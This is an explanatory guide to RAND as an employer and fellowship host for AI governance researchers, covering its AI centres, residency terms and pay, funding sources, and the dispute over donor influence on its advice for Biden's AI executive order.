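# RAND as an employer and fellowship host for AI governance researchers

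## How RAND came to work on frontier AI

RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation that studies public policy, mostly for governments. It began in 1946 as Project RAND, a US Army Air Forces research project, and became an independent organisation in 1948. RAND says its name is a contraction of "research and development". Many people know RAND for its Cold War work on nuclear deterrence, but its researchers also study health care, education and housing. RAND has four offices in the United States, three in Europe and one in Australia.

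RAND set up all its main centres for work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) after Jason Matheny became its president in July 2022. The centres are all in one research division, RAND Global and Emerging Risks (GER).

### What kind of organisation RAND is

More than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors pay for RAND's research, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*, and government agencies are the most important of them. RAND does part of its federal work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run for US agencies under long-term contracts. According to *FFRDCs* (2025), a primer from MITRE, another nonprofit that operates such centres, an FFRDC gets special access to government data and resources. In return, it must stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and may not compete with industry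 for other government work.

RAND operates four FFRDCs today. Three serve the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War): Project AIR FORCE, which dates from 1946; the Arroyo Center, which has worked for the Army since 1982; and the National Defense Research Institute, whose clients include the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff and the Navy. The fourth, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, works for the Department of Homeland Security. All four produce studies and analysis rather than building weapons or running laboratories.

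GER is one of RAND's seven US research divisions, and its AI centres depend heavily on gifts. They start much of their own research, whereas in most of RAND, clients and grantmakers bring the questions. But because GER is not an FFRDC, its centres probably work less closely with the agencies whose data an FFRDC can see.

RAND also differs from the other places where someone might study AI policy. It has a graduate school, with the oldest and largest doctoral programme in public policy in the United States, but most of its researchers work on projects for sponsors and have less say over their topics than a professor would. Unlike an advocacy group, it does not campaign for particular policies or political outcomes, though its researchers testify before Congress and make recommendations in their reports. In one report on pandemic defence, which RAND publicised in autumn 2025, researchers urged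 policymakers to expand stockpiles of respirators and air-cleaning systems. RAND is also not a government agency. It has no regulatory power, and a board of trustees chooses its president. The US government entrusts it with classified research, but most of what RAND produces is public and free to read.

### Matheny's arrival

Matheny came to AI from public health. He was working on HIV prevention in India when news broke that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube, and he began to read whatever he could find on biotechnology and risk. That reading led him to national security and to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, where he became director in 2015. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and in 2021 joined the White House to lead policy on technology and national security. According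 to RAND (2022), he became its sixth president on 5 July 2022, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011.

RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from Matheny's first weeks, lists his priorities as strengthening democracies in their competition with autocracies, preventing technological disaster, and countering what RAND calls Truth Decay, the shrinking role of facts in public life. As an example of the technological risk, he said that synthesising a new virus from scratch cost about 100,000 dollars while developing a vaccine cost more than a billion, which gave the attacker an advantage of 10,000 to 1 that nobody knew how to fix. He also wanted RAND to build the kind of deep expertise on China that it had once had on the Soviet Union.

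That interview is mostly about catastrophe from new technology in general, with biology as the worked example. It barely covers AI as a separate subject. RAND's centres have kept biology and AI together ever since, which makes more sense given Matheny's history.

### Two centres in one new division

In April 2023, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave 5.5 million dollars for the new programme, which Matheny could spend at his discretion. He put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, 2023).

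GER's founding date is not well publicised. RAND (2024) lists it among the results of a fundraising campaign that ran from March 2020 to November 2024 and raised 466 million dollars across the whole organisation. The campaign produced 18 new centres, institutes and chairs. GER was running by April 2024, when RAND advertised for an *Associate Director, Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP)*, who would work with GER's quality assurance manager.

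TASP was one of the division's first two centres. Its founding director was Jeff Alstott, a specialist in complex networks who had worked in many of the same offices as Matheny. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography on the site of the Singapore Conference on AI, says he worked as a programme manager at IARPA and held posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office. TASP studied how "dual-use" technologies, those with both civilian and military or harmful uses, change global competition and security. Its stated aim was to make the United States and its allies more competitive and more secure.

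The other was the Meselson Center, led by Sella Nevo. Nevo, an information security expert, had come from Google, where he led a team that applied machine learning to humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting. The centre had a narrower brief than TASP, covering risks that could affect hundreds of millions of lives, with a focus on biosecurity and AI security (protecting AI systems from theft and attack). Its best-known work was on securing model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. In September 2024, in RAND's *Associate Director, Meselson Center (MC), Global and Emerging Risks (GER)*, it described itself as a 20-million-dollar centre and expected to double in size within a year or two.

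So in 2024 an applicant interested in AI found the work divided somewhat oddly. TASP did most of the AI policy work, while biosecurity researchers in the Meselson Center worked on the engineering problem of keeping models out of the wrong hands.

### The merger into CAST

On 1 October 2025 the two centres merged into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), with Nevo as founding director. In its announcement, RAND presented the merger as uniting policy analysis with technical expertise, but the centres' work also overlapped, since both had claimed AI and biotechnology as subjects.

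CAST has grown quickly. It had about 75 full-time staff in June 2026, less than three years after the two original centres started, according to RAND's job advertisement *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. This implies that the centres started no earlier than mid-2023. Not all of the 75 are researchers, because the successful candidate would direct ten operations and administrative staff. On the research side, RAND advertised in early 2026 for someone to lead the AI security portfolio, which had two teams and more than 15 researchers in total.

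A page that describes a job or fellowship "at TASP" either predates the October 2025 name change or doesn't reflect it, and the position itself may also have changed.

### New leadership at GER in 2026

GER got a new head shortly after the merger. Jim Mitre, who had led the division, had spent more than a decade in senior roles at the Defense Department, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. On 12 January 2026 he became RAND's chief research officer, in charge of all its US-based research, as RAND (2026) announced. Matan Chorev took over GER on 12 March. He had joined RAND a year earlier as GER's deputy director, after serving as second-in-command of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, according to RAND (2026). In July 2026 RAND's *Leadership* page listed Matheny, Mitre and Chorev in those three posts.

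The division has also changed how it describes its purpose, as two advertisements for the same job show. In autumn 2024, RAND's *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division (GER)* described research centres "focused on catastrophic threats to humanity from emerging technologies". The March 2026 version, RAND's *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*, still mentions challenges to civilisation, but it offers decision-makers help with the "national security and geopolitical implications" of those challenges. It also adds centres on artificial general intelligence and on American grand strategy, and names chairs for Taiwan, Korea, Israel and Russia.

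Advertisements are weak evidence of what people do at work, and some of this may only reflect a change of audience in Washington. But it is consistent with GER's appointments, since its two most recent heads came from defence and diplomacy. An applicant who thinks about AI mainly as a danger to humanity as a whole will probably have to explain that danger in terms a security official would use.

### CAST in late 2026

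As of October 2026, RAND divided CAST's work into eight research areas, three of them biological. "AIxBio" covers how AI could help someone misuse biology, and includes Canary, a joint initiative with the AI evaluation organisation METR. Bioresilience covers detecting and containing outbreaks, including those of new pathogens. Mirror biology studies a potential form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Such life could endanger people, animals and plants, and CAST aims to help policymakers avoid the routes that lead to it.

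Four other areas concern AI more directly. AI security researchers study how to protect frontier systems and what those systems can do in cyberattacks. Compute researchers measure how much computing power frontier AI needs and study how governments could use that computing power as a policy tool. The AI and energy area covers the electricity it requires. Technology policy and governance is the most focused on law, and its researchers develop and criticise specific legal and policy options.

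The eighth area, "AI Analysts", is an attempt to build AI systems that do CAST's own research "at machine speed and scale". RAND gives little detail, but a junior researcher might reasonably ask about it at interview.

A few projects give a better sense of the work than the labels do:

- With the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, RAND researchers examined more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology. They picked out 57 at the frontier of capability and rated 13 of those as high priorities for reducing risk.
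- Another RAND team identified 66 barriers to expanding the American power grid, and estimated that removing them could free 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030.
- CAST has given the US government and frontier AI companies recommendations for data centres that could withstand attack by the most capable states, as Nevo described in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026).

In the same interview, Nevo said CAST's role was to bring together technologists, national security officials and policymakers, and claimed that it was "pretty uniquely placed" to do so. As director, he has an interest in promoting CAST, but the mix of people he employs reflects that aim.

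In mid-November 2026, RAND's *Staff* page listed Bill Zito as associate director and head of AI policy, Erich Devendorf as head of AI security and Steph Guerra as head of AIxBio. Henry Willis, also a professor at RAND's graduate school, led the work on biorisk and resilience, and Mark McEuen ran operations.

The posts beneath them are open to a wide range of backgrounds, though none of the three described here is a first job. For one in mid-2026, RAND accepted doctorates in fields from computer science, physics and cybersecurity to political science and international relations, and required at least three years of professional experience. For a biosecurity post in late 2025, RAND wanted biologists or computational biologists with a doctorate and three years of experience, a master's degree and six, or a bachelor's and eight. In April 2026, RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) sought someone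 to contribute to and lead research on AI as it relates to national or global security and US policy.

### The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI

GER's other AI centre began separately, as an initiative on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that RAND launched in December 2023. AGI means AI with human-level or better cognition across a wide variety of tasks. By March 2026 the initiative had become the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which Joel Predd directs.

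In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd reduce the agenda to the question of how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They do not claim to know when AGI will come, or whether it will. They argue that if planners assume AGI is impossible and it then arrives, they will have no ideas ready, so researchers should treat it as a credible possibility and work through what follows. Defence planners commonly reason this way when they prepare for wars they think unlikely. The approach also lets researchers who disagree about timelines work together.

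Much of that work takes the form of games. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, in which officials, industry leaders and academics act out their response to a global disruption caused by advanced AI. Its other researchers write on strategy and on what governments should already be planning for. Mitre and Predd list technologists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional experts among the people they have brought together.

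CAST therefore suits people who can secure a computer network, test a model or judge whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous, as well as lawyers and policy analysts who want to work out the details of a specific rule. The AGI centre is a better fit for strategists, economists, China specialists and anyone who would enjoy designing and running crisis exercises for officials. A political scientist could plausibly go to either, and would do well to read a few recent reports from both before applying.

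## Fellowships, fixed-term residencies and staff posts

Outsiders mostly join CAST for a fixed period. RAND had eleven posts open in early May 2026, and the nine at CAST were all fixed-term, which suits a centre that depends on gifts (RAND, 2026). The only "regular" post, meaning one with no end date, was for an astronautical engineer elsewhere in RAND. Several of CAST's advertisements mention options for longer-term employment afterwards, so people seem to arrange permanent jobs there after joining.

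Three of the nine CAST posts were residencies, which are salaried research jobs. Four were for research leads, who run a line of work and deal with officials. Project managers and operations staff handle hiring, budgets and schedules. Other people come to RAND without a staff job, as fellows on a stipend, students at its graduate school, or summer associates, who are graduate students hired for 12 weeks.

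### The fellowship, and whether it is still open

The fellowship used to be the most open way into RAND. In July 2025, according to RAND's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, fellows did independent research on technology and security with a RAND expert as mentor. They could be anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. They typically started with one year, could stay for two more, and could spend up to a day a week on research for RAND's clients.

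By February 2026 RAND had cut the typical fellowship to six months, though renewals could still extend it to three years. RAND's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* listed much the same terms in May 2026. Fellows in the United States received a stipend of $40,000 to $200,000, presumably a yearly rate, plus help with health and dental insurance. Pay in the UK depended on experience. Fellows could work full- or part-time, remotely or from an office.

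They also had to be able to obtain a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information. Governments usually limit clearances to citizens, but RAND accepted anyone who had lived in the UK for at least 12 months, as well as US and UK citizens.

CAST has probably stopped taking fellowship applications. The May notice appeared on an effective altruism jobs board, in an AI-written summary that may have stayed up after the programme ended. In October 2026 RAND invited applications for staff roles at CAST in the United States and Europe, and mentioned students at its graduate school but not fellows. In late November RAND's *Educational Opportunities* listed fellowships for nuclear researchers, the military and the Department of Homeland Security, but none for AI. CAST may still take fellows by invitation, which the centre could confirm by email.

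### Residencies: levels and pay

A resident is an employee on a fixed-term contract, and RAND grades residents as associates, specialists or experts. An associate normally needs one of the following:

- a PhD
- a master's degree and three years of relevant work
- a bachelor's degree and five years of relevant work

A specialist needs three more years of work in each case. RAND has used the expert level for its most senior residents but has not given a separate minimum for it in the advertisements.

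Pay depends on level, subject and date. The ranges below come from RAND in July 2025 and early 2026, and from its *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* in June 2026.

| Residency | Associate | Specialist | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, July 2025 | $115,400–$167,300 | $137,000–$209,000 | $157,800–$246,600 |
| AI security, early 2026 | $118,500–$171,900 | $146,200–$211,900 | $167,300–$261,400 |
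| AI policy, June 2026 | $110,900–$152,500 | $126,400–$183,300 | Not advertised |

In 2026 RAND offered security residents roughly 7 to 16 percent more than policy residents at the same level. The policy ranges had also fallen since the previous summer. One reason may be that RAND classed policy residents as "technical residents" in 2025, but in 2026 used similar titles for security staff and not for the policy posts. Policy pay ranges have not been stable in any case. In January 2026, RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* gave a range of $88,000 to $211,900.

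Residency contracts have become longer. In July 2025 RAND offered policy residents one year, renewable up to a total of three, terms it said would "create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". Security residents got two years in early 2026, and by April 2026 RAND was offering policy residents all three years in one contract.

RAND's position on part-time work is less clear. In 2025 it would consider policy residents working at least 20 hours a week, but in June 2026 it wanted full-time candidates. In October it still said that most people could work for CAST full- or part-time, so applicants may want to ask whether a specific post can be part-time.

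### What the different residents do

Policy residents design studies, interview people and write briefs for senior officials, sometimes at short notice. In April 2026 RAND wanted applicants with degrees in public policy, economics, international relations, law or similar subjects. For the June post it also accepted degrees in computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and it asked applicants to show that they knew how AI was likely to develop and what governments might do about it.

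Security residents do more technical work. They might map how an attacker could steal an AI system, or write software to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. RAND wanted people who could program, had experience managing teams and budgets, and had worked in security, software or hardware engineering. Experience of offensive cyber work was an advantage. Applicants could send code instead of a writing sample.

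RAND has a separate biosecurity track, and its *AI & Biosecurity Research Resident* post was open in May 2026. The biosecurity post RAND advertised in late 2025 had the same minimum as the specialist level. RAND has also advertised two-year contracts for engineers to build and secure the systems that both security and biosecurity researchers use.

These rules leave few openings for people at the start of a career. The clearest exception is RAND's *Associate AI Security Resident* (May 2026), which required only a master's degree, or a bachelor's degree and one year of practical work on AI. It had two grades of its own, Associate I at $90,400 to $134,400 and Associate II at $121,700 to $176,500. But it required the same skills as the more senior security residency, including experience of leading teams and managing budgets. Few people one year out of university could meet those requirements,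 but RAND may have copied them over without much thought, so a strong junior applicant could reasonably apply anyway.

Some of RAND's 2025 posts were more junior. The *Technical AI Policy Associate* post, from August, paid $47,100 to $68,100 at its lowest grade. The *AI Evaluations Research Associate* post, from July, offered work on the code and tests that researchers use to measure dangerous AI capabilities. Both were one-year appointments that RAND could extend to three years.

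### What the pay figures include

RAND's advertised pay ranges usually include "sabbatic pay", which eligible employees receive for each vacation day they take, on top of their normal salary. According to RAND's benefits guide, taking all 20 days in a year adds 5 percent of annual salary. That is about two-thirds of a day's pay for each day off.

The base salary is therefore lower than it looks. If the range for policy residents assumes that they take every vacation day, $110,900 includes a base of about $105,600, and $183,300 includes about $174,600. Someone who took no vacation would earn only the base. RAND offers sabbatical pay only for "many positions", so a candidate would need to check whether an offer includes it before comparing that offer with one from elsewhere.

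For employees under 35, RAND's retirement contributions are 5 percent of earnings up to the cap for Social Security tax and 10 percent above it. The rates rise with age. These contributions belong fully to the employee only after four years of service, which is longer than a single three-year contract. A resident who expects to leave after three years may want to ask how much they would keep.

Other benefits include health insurance, 10 days of sick pay a year and six weeks of parental leave at full pay. RAND also counts as a public service employer under the American programme that forgives some student loans, which could matter to someone with a large law school debt.

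### Research leads and operations staff

A research lead has more contact with government than most residents do. In early 2026 RAND sought a research lead for AI security policy to deal with the White House, regulators, intelligence agencies and foreign governments. The lead would organise briefings, represent RAND at congressional hearings and turn technical findings into recommendations. RAND wanted someone with at least six years of policy experience and an established reputation in the field.

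Operations work is a way into CAST for people who are good at running things but do not want to do research. RAND's *AI / Bio Research Project Manager for CAST (Term)* post, from spring 2026 and since closed, covered recruitment, budgets, purchasing and the management of research projects. It required four years of operations experience, though a relevant master's degree could count for two of those years. RAND wanted ten years or more for the more senior job of associate director of operations.

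### The RAND School and the summer programme

The RAND School of Public Policy, which has campuses in Santa Monica and the Washington area, is a slower route but requires much less experience. Two of its several degrees are especially relevant to AI governance. The master's in national security policy dates from 2024 and the one in technology policy from 2025, according to *RAND School of Public Policy*, a list from the school's accreditor, WSCUC. RAND says a student can finish one master's in as little as nine months or both in 18 months.

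The doctorate has the clearest funding. In 2024 the school, then called the Pardee RAND Graduate School, expected to admit 10 to 20 doctoral students a year. Its *Ph.D. Graduate Student in Policy Analysis* describes scholarships that cover tuition and a fellowship worth upward of $30,000 a year, which students earn by working on RAND projects of their choice. CAST takes on students from the school, so a doctoral student could in principle earn that money there.

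Students on the newer master's degrees may not get the same package. The school offers them scholarships, but a tuition scholarship would not cover living costs as a stipend does. Applicants can ask about funding at the school's online information sessions in December 2026. RAND School of Public Policy's *Public Policy Graduate Programs* lists one on the 10th for the MPhil and PhD and one on the 16th for the master's degrees.

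The summer associate programme is open to students at other universities. It has recruited almost 1,700 people since 1960, and RAND (2026) describes it as its main pipeline for future staff. Each student does a 12-week research project and presents it to colleagues. But few associates work on AI at RAND's specialist centres. Of the 14 associates in summer 2026, RAND assigned two to GER projects, one of them with Predd, who directs the AGI centre.

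For the national security track, RAND wanted doctoral students who had completed at least two years and were within two years of finishing. It also took master's students in engineering, computer science and AI. Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month* put the total pay at about $15,000 before tax, with no help towards moving costs. The deadline for summer 2026 was 1 December 2025. If RAND has kept the same calendar, the deadline for 2027 has just passed.

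### The terms side by side

RAND prefers residents who could obtain a US security clearance, which requires citizenship, but it accepts others. The research lead in AI security policy must be able to obtain one. Job boards can obscure this difference. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with clearances, labelled the security residency "Secret" and on-site, although RAND had made clearance optional and allowed remote work in its own text. RAND's jobs portal is more reliable and shows what is open now.

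| Way in | Length | Pay | Minimum qualifications | Place | Clearance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow (probably closed) | Typically 6 months, up to 3 years | $40,000–$200,000 in the US | Undergraduate to mid-career | Remote, or US and UK offices | Must be able to obtain a US or UK clearance | RAND, May 2026 |
| Policy resident | 3 years | $110,900–$183,300 | PhD, master's + 3 years, or bachelor's + 5 | US; Washington preferred, remote possible | US preferred | RAND, June 2026 |
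| Security resident | 2 years | $118,500–$261,400 | PhD, master's + 3 years, or bachelor's + 5 | US; remote possible | US preferred | RAND, early 2026 |
| Associate security resident | 3 years | $90,400–$176,500 | Master's, or bachelor's + 1 year | US; remote possible | US preferred | RAND, May 2026 |
| Research lead, AI security policy | 2 years | $146,200–$261,400 | PhD + 3 years, master's + 6, or bachelor's + 8; 6 years in policy | Washington | Must be able to obtain a US clearance | RAND, early 2026 |
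| Project manager | 3 years | $75,700–$156,500 | Bachelor's + 4 years in operations | US offices, partly from home | US preferred | RAND, spring 2026 |
| Doctoral student | Length of the degree | Tuition, and $30,000 or more a year | Bachelor's | Santa Monica | None stated | Pardee RAND Graduate School, 2024 |
| Summer associate | 12 weeks | $32 an hour | Doctoral student; some master's students | US; remote possible | Only for some projects | RAND, summer 2026 |

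CAST also recruits in San Francisco, which is not one of the four US offices listed on RAND's careers site. Anyone taking a job there should ask where they would work.

### Two applicants

Under the June 2026 rules, a US citizen with a master's degree in computer science and four years of relevant work could apply to be a policy resident at associate level, for three years at $110,900 to $152,500. She would need two more years of relevant work to apply at specialist level. Her degree would be a doubtful fit for the April version of the job, and if all four years were in ordinary software engineering, she would still have to show that she understood AI policy.

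The security track would probably pay her more. As an associate she could earn $118,500 to $171,900 on a two-year contract, if she had the engineering and management experience. In the junior version, her master's alone would meet the minimum for Associate I, a three-year post paying $90,400 to $134,400, and with four years of work experience she could make a case for Associate II. She should find out which grade RAND has in mind before she discusses salary.

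She could not be a research lead yet, because the role requires six years of experience for someone with a master's degree. The project manager job would suit her only if she had worked in operations. If CAST reopened the fellowship, she would meet its clearance rule. She could also apply to the RAND School, though a residency would pay far better.

Suppose the applicant is a citizen of neither country, but has lived in the UK for two years and has the right to work there. He would meet the residence rule for the fellowship, which typically lasts six months and pays according to experience, but that route is probably closed. His best chance of staying in the UK is therefore a staff job at RAND's Cambridge office. The salaries above are for American posts and probably don't apply there.

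If he is willing to move, the security residencies are his most promising option. RAND does not require citizenship for them and said in 2026 that it would consider helping with a US visa. With the same degree and experience as the first applicant, he could apply for the same grades at the same pay. His citizenship would not rule him out of the policy residencies either, but RAND did not mention visa help for them in April or June, so he would need to ask about it early. He could not become the research lead for AI security policy, and he could be a summer associate only if he were a student living in the United States with permission to work there.

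The doctorate is also open to non-citizens without a US work permit, and about a third of the school's students came from abroad in 2024. For those with a policy background, it may be the most realistic way into RAND, although it means several years in Santa Monica on a student's income.

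## Who pays for the AI work, and the dispute over donors' influence

Gifts allow CAST to start much of its own research, while most of RAND works on questions from clients. That freedom appeals to researchers who already know what they want to study. RAND invites further donations on the centre's page, and journalists and politicians have been asking since 2023 how much its donors decide.

### RAND's income in fiscal 2025

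RAND took in $96.7 million in contributions in the year to September 2025, almost three times the previous year's $32.7 million, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Revenue from contracts and grants stayed flat at about $426 million. Federal agencies provided 92 percent of RAND's US contract and grant revenue, up from 89 percent.

Contributions rose from about 6 percent of RAND's total income to 17 percent in one year. The share of private money is probably higher than that, because RAND counts some foundation grants under "contracts and grants". RAND also spent $69 million more on research than in the previous year. Contract income was flat, so gifts probably covered a good part of the increase.

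The accounts don't support attributing the whole rise to AI. At the end of each year, RAND lists the gifts, including promised ones, that donors have restricted to a purpose and that it has not yet used. GER's balance rose from $8.6 million to $18.6 million, while the balance for RAND's general support rose by more, from $18.4 million to $42.2 million. GER accounts for only about a quarter of the total increase, and it works on biosecurity and geopolitics as well as AI. However, these balances exclude any money that RAND received and spent within the year.

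In September 2025, one donor, whom RAND did not name, accounted for about 68 percent of the contributions RAND had been promised but not yet received, or roughly $35 million. If that donor supports AI work, a decision not to renew could hurt CAST badly, but CAST is less exposed if the money is for something else.

### Open Philanthropy and other donors

The donor at the centre of the dispute is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and worry a great deal about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

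Open Philanthropy's largest AI-related gift to RAND was $10.5 million in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation* (2023). Like the other gifts, Matheny could spend it at his discretion. He put all of a $6 million gift into TASP in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2024). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) lists a smaller gift in May 2025, with the same four uses as the October 2023 gift.

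| Date | Amount | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a centre for China studies | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
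| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same as October 2023 | Good Ventures |

These gifts total $32 million. Only the last one falls in fiscal 2025, so they account for very little of that year's jump in contributions.

Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023, Politico reported that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy later listed a $14 million biosecurity gift, partly for training new specialists. This may be the same gift after an increase.

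Critics often say that RAND received "more than $15 million" from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That figure covers the April and May gifts but leaves out October's. The total for the year was at least $26 million.

Some of Open Philanthropy's money also reached RAND through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy gave nearly $3 million to fund Horizon's first group of fellows. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk.

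Another donor from the AI safety world, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave TASP about $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

### Canary: from a gift to a research programme

The Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, funded Canary, RAND's joint project with METR on testing frontier AI. It raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Most of the remaining $21 million or so presumably went to RAND.

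The group's members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. They may not all have paid for Canary, but CAST has found support outside effective altruism. METR announced the money nine days into RAND's fiscal 2025, so the Canary funding could also account for part of that year's rise in contributions.

METR and RAND divide the work by type of danger. METR tests how well AI systems can act on their own, and RAND mostly studies misuse, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They aim to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to be rigorously tested for safety before release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024). They also plan to share their results with other researchers. RAND's *Canary* lists RAND's discretionary research funds as another source of money for related work.

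Donor money has a clear advantage for model testing, because outsiders would have more reason to doubt the results if AI companies paid for tests of their own models. The two organisations had already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic by 2024.

RAND does not list Canary's staff on the project's page, so it is hard to tell how many jobs the gift created. The evaluations post that RAND advertised in July 2025 closely fits the project, and its funding may have come from Canary. Applicants for similar work may want to ask whether their salary would come from Canary and what RAND plans to do after 2027.

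### Do gifts explain the fixed-term posts?

Funding from gifts probably explains much of the use of fixed-term contracts, though this is an inference. A gift usually pays for a few years of work, and a centre funded by gifts cannot be sure of paying someone for longer. In September 2025, RAND expected to receive half of its promised contributions within a year and the other half within five years. A three-year contract fits that schedule much better than a permanent one.

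The training programme that Open Philanthropy paid for is an even clearer case, because training is temporary by design.

But in 2025 RAND gave a different reason for its short contracts, saying they would create urgency. It may also value the turnover, since people who leave for government take what they have learned with them. RAND also lengthened its policy residencies from one year to three, which suggests that managers have some choice over contract length even when donors are paying.

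### RAND and Biden's executive order

In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Licensing would require companies to get the government's permission to work on the most capable models. Alstott said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. Politico revealed the email in October 2023, and RAND confirmed it, saying Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan was unfinished.

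Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee that September about the dangers of advanced AI, especially in biology. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies developing certain powerful models to tell the government how they trained the models and what safety tests showed.

In December Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the report in a letter to Matheny (2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that a senior RAND information scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. RAND's spokesperson described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations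 for some provisions.

RAND's general defence was that this is a think tank's job. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that it researches "critical topics of the day" and then shares the research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

Cruz was not satisfied and pointed out that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. He asked RAND to identify everyone who had worked on it, and to name any staff whom other organisations had paid to work at RAND. Much of the letter concerns a different complaint, that RAND had helped the Biden administration censor social media.

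### Matheny's seat at Anthropic

Cruz also objected to Matheny's place on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees the company. Matheny had joined it in September 2023. Cruz wrote a year later as if Matheny were still a member, but Matheny had left in December 2023.

Before the trustee left, Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". That answers the suspicion that he stood to make money, but it is less convincing on the broader problem that he helped oversee an AI company while his staff advised the White House on rules for AI companies. His departure ended the conflict, but he was still a trustee when Biden signed the order.

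### Did the donors shape RAND's advice?

The charge against RAND has three steps:

1. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to adopt certain policies on AI.
2. RAND recommended those policies.
3. RAND did so because of the money.

There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy had policy aims. It made its AI gifts under the heading "potential risks from advanced AI", and it wanted officials to take those risks seriously. Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both 2023 AI gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board that year. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it.

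The accusation of commercial motives is much weaker. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also argued that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden the big companies most. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that RAND was pushing for it on Anthropic's behalf.

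RAND's advice overlapped with its donor's concerns. Alstott and Matheny both recommended licensing to Congress and emphasised long-term dangers. The order matched those concerns less closely. It required reports from companies rather than licences, and the opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mentions fraud, bias, lost jobs and disinformation alongside national security. Cruz's point about the six recommendations is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but not that donors influenced RAND.

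The last step is the hardest to support. Alstott was already circulating his licensing plan in the month of the first gift, so he had probably formed his views beforehand. Matheny had worried about catastrophic technology for much of his career, and Open Philanthropy said his earlier work had impressed it. The simplest explanation is that the grantmaker chose people who already agreed with it. Cruz's letter relies on grants, board seats and similar recommendations, and cites no case in which a donor asked RAND to change a conclusion.

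That doesn't fully clear RAND, because Matheny's relationship with Open Philanthropy began well before 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to his think tank at Georgetown before it launched in 2019. No one, including Matheny, could easily say exactly how his views would have developed without that support.

### How far RAND's safeguards help

Hiday said RAND had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". CAST's page also links to a list of RAND's funders. Matheny's discretion over the gifts offers some protection too, since Open Philanthropy did not have to approve each study. But it also gave one person with long-standing ties to the donor control over a lot of money.

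Review and disclosure rules work best for published reports, because readers can check them and look up who funded them. Alstott's licensing plan was not a RAND report, and the drafts for the White House were working documents that the public learned of from journalists. RAND's safeguards were therefore least effective in the cases that caused the most trouble. Requiring staff to disclose their main funders whenever they send policy proposals to officials would help more than another round of review.

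Donors can also influence policy without changing any findings, in a way that no review of a report would catch. If they pay for more researchers who worry about catastrophic risk, officials will hear more from such people. This is too much like ordinary philanthropy to count as corruption, but it gives rich people a larger say in what Washington discusses.

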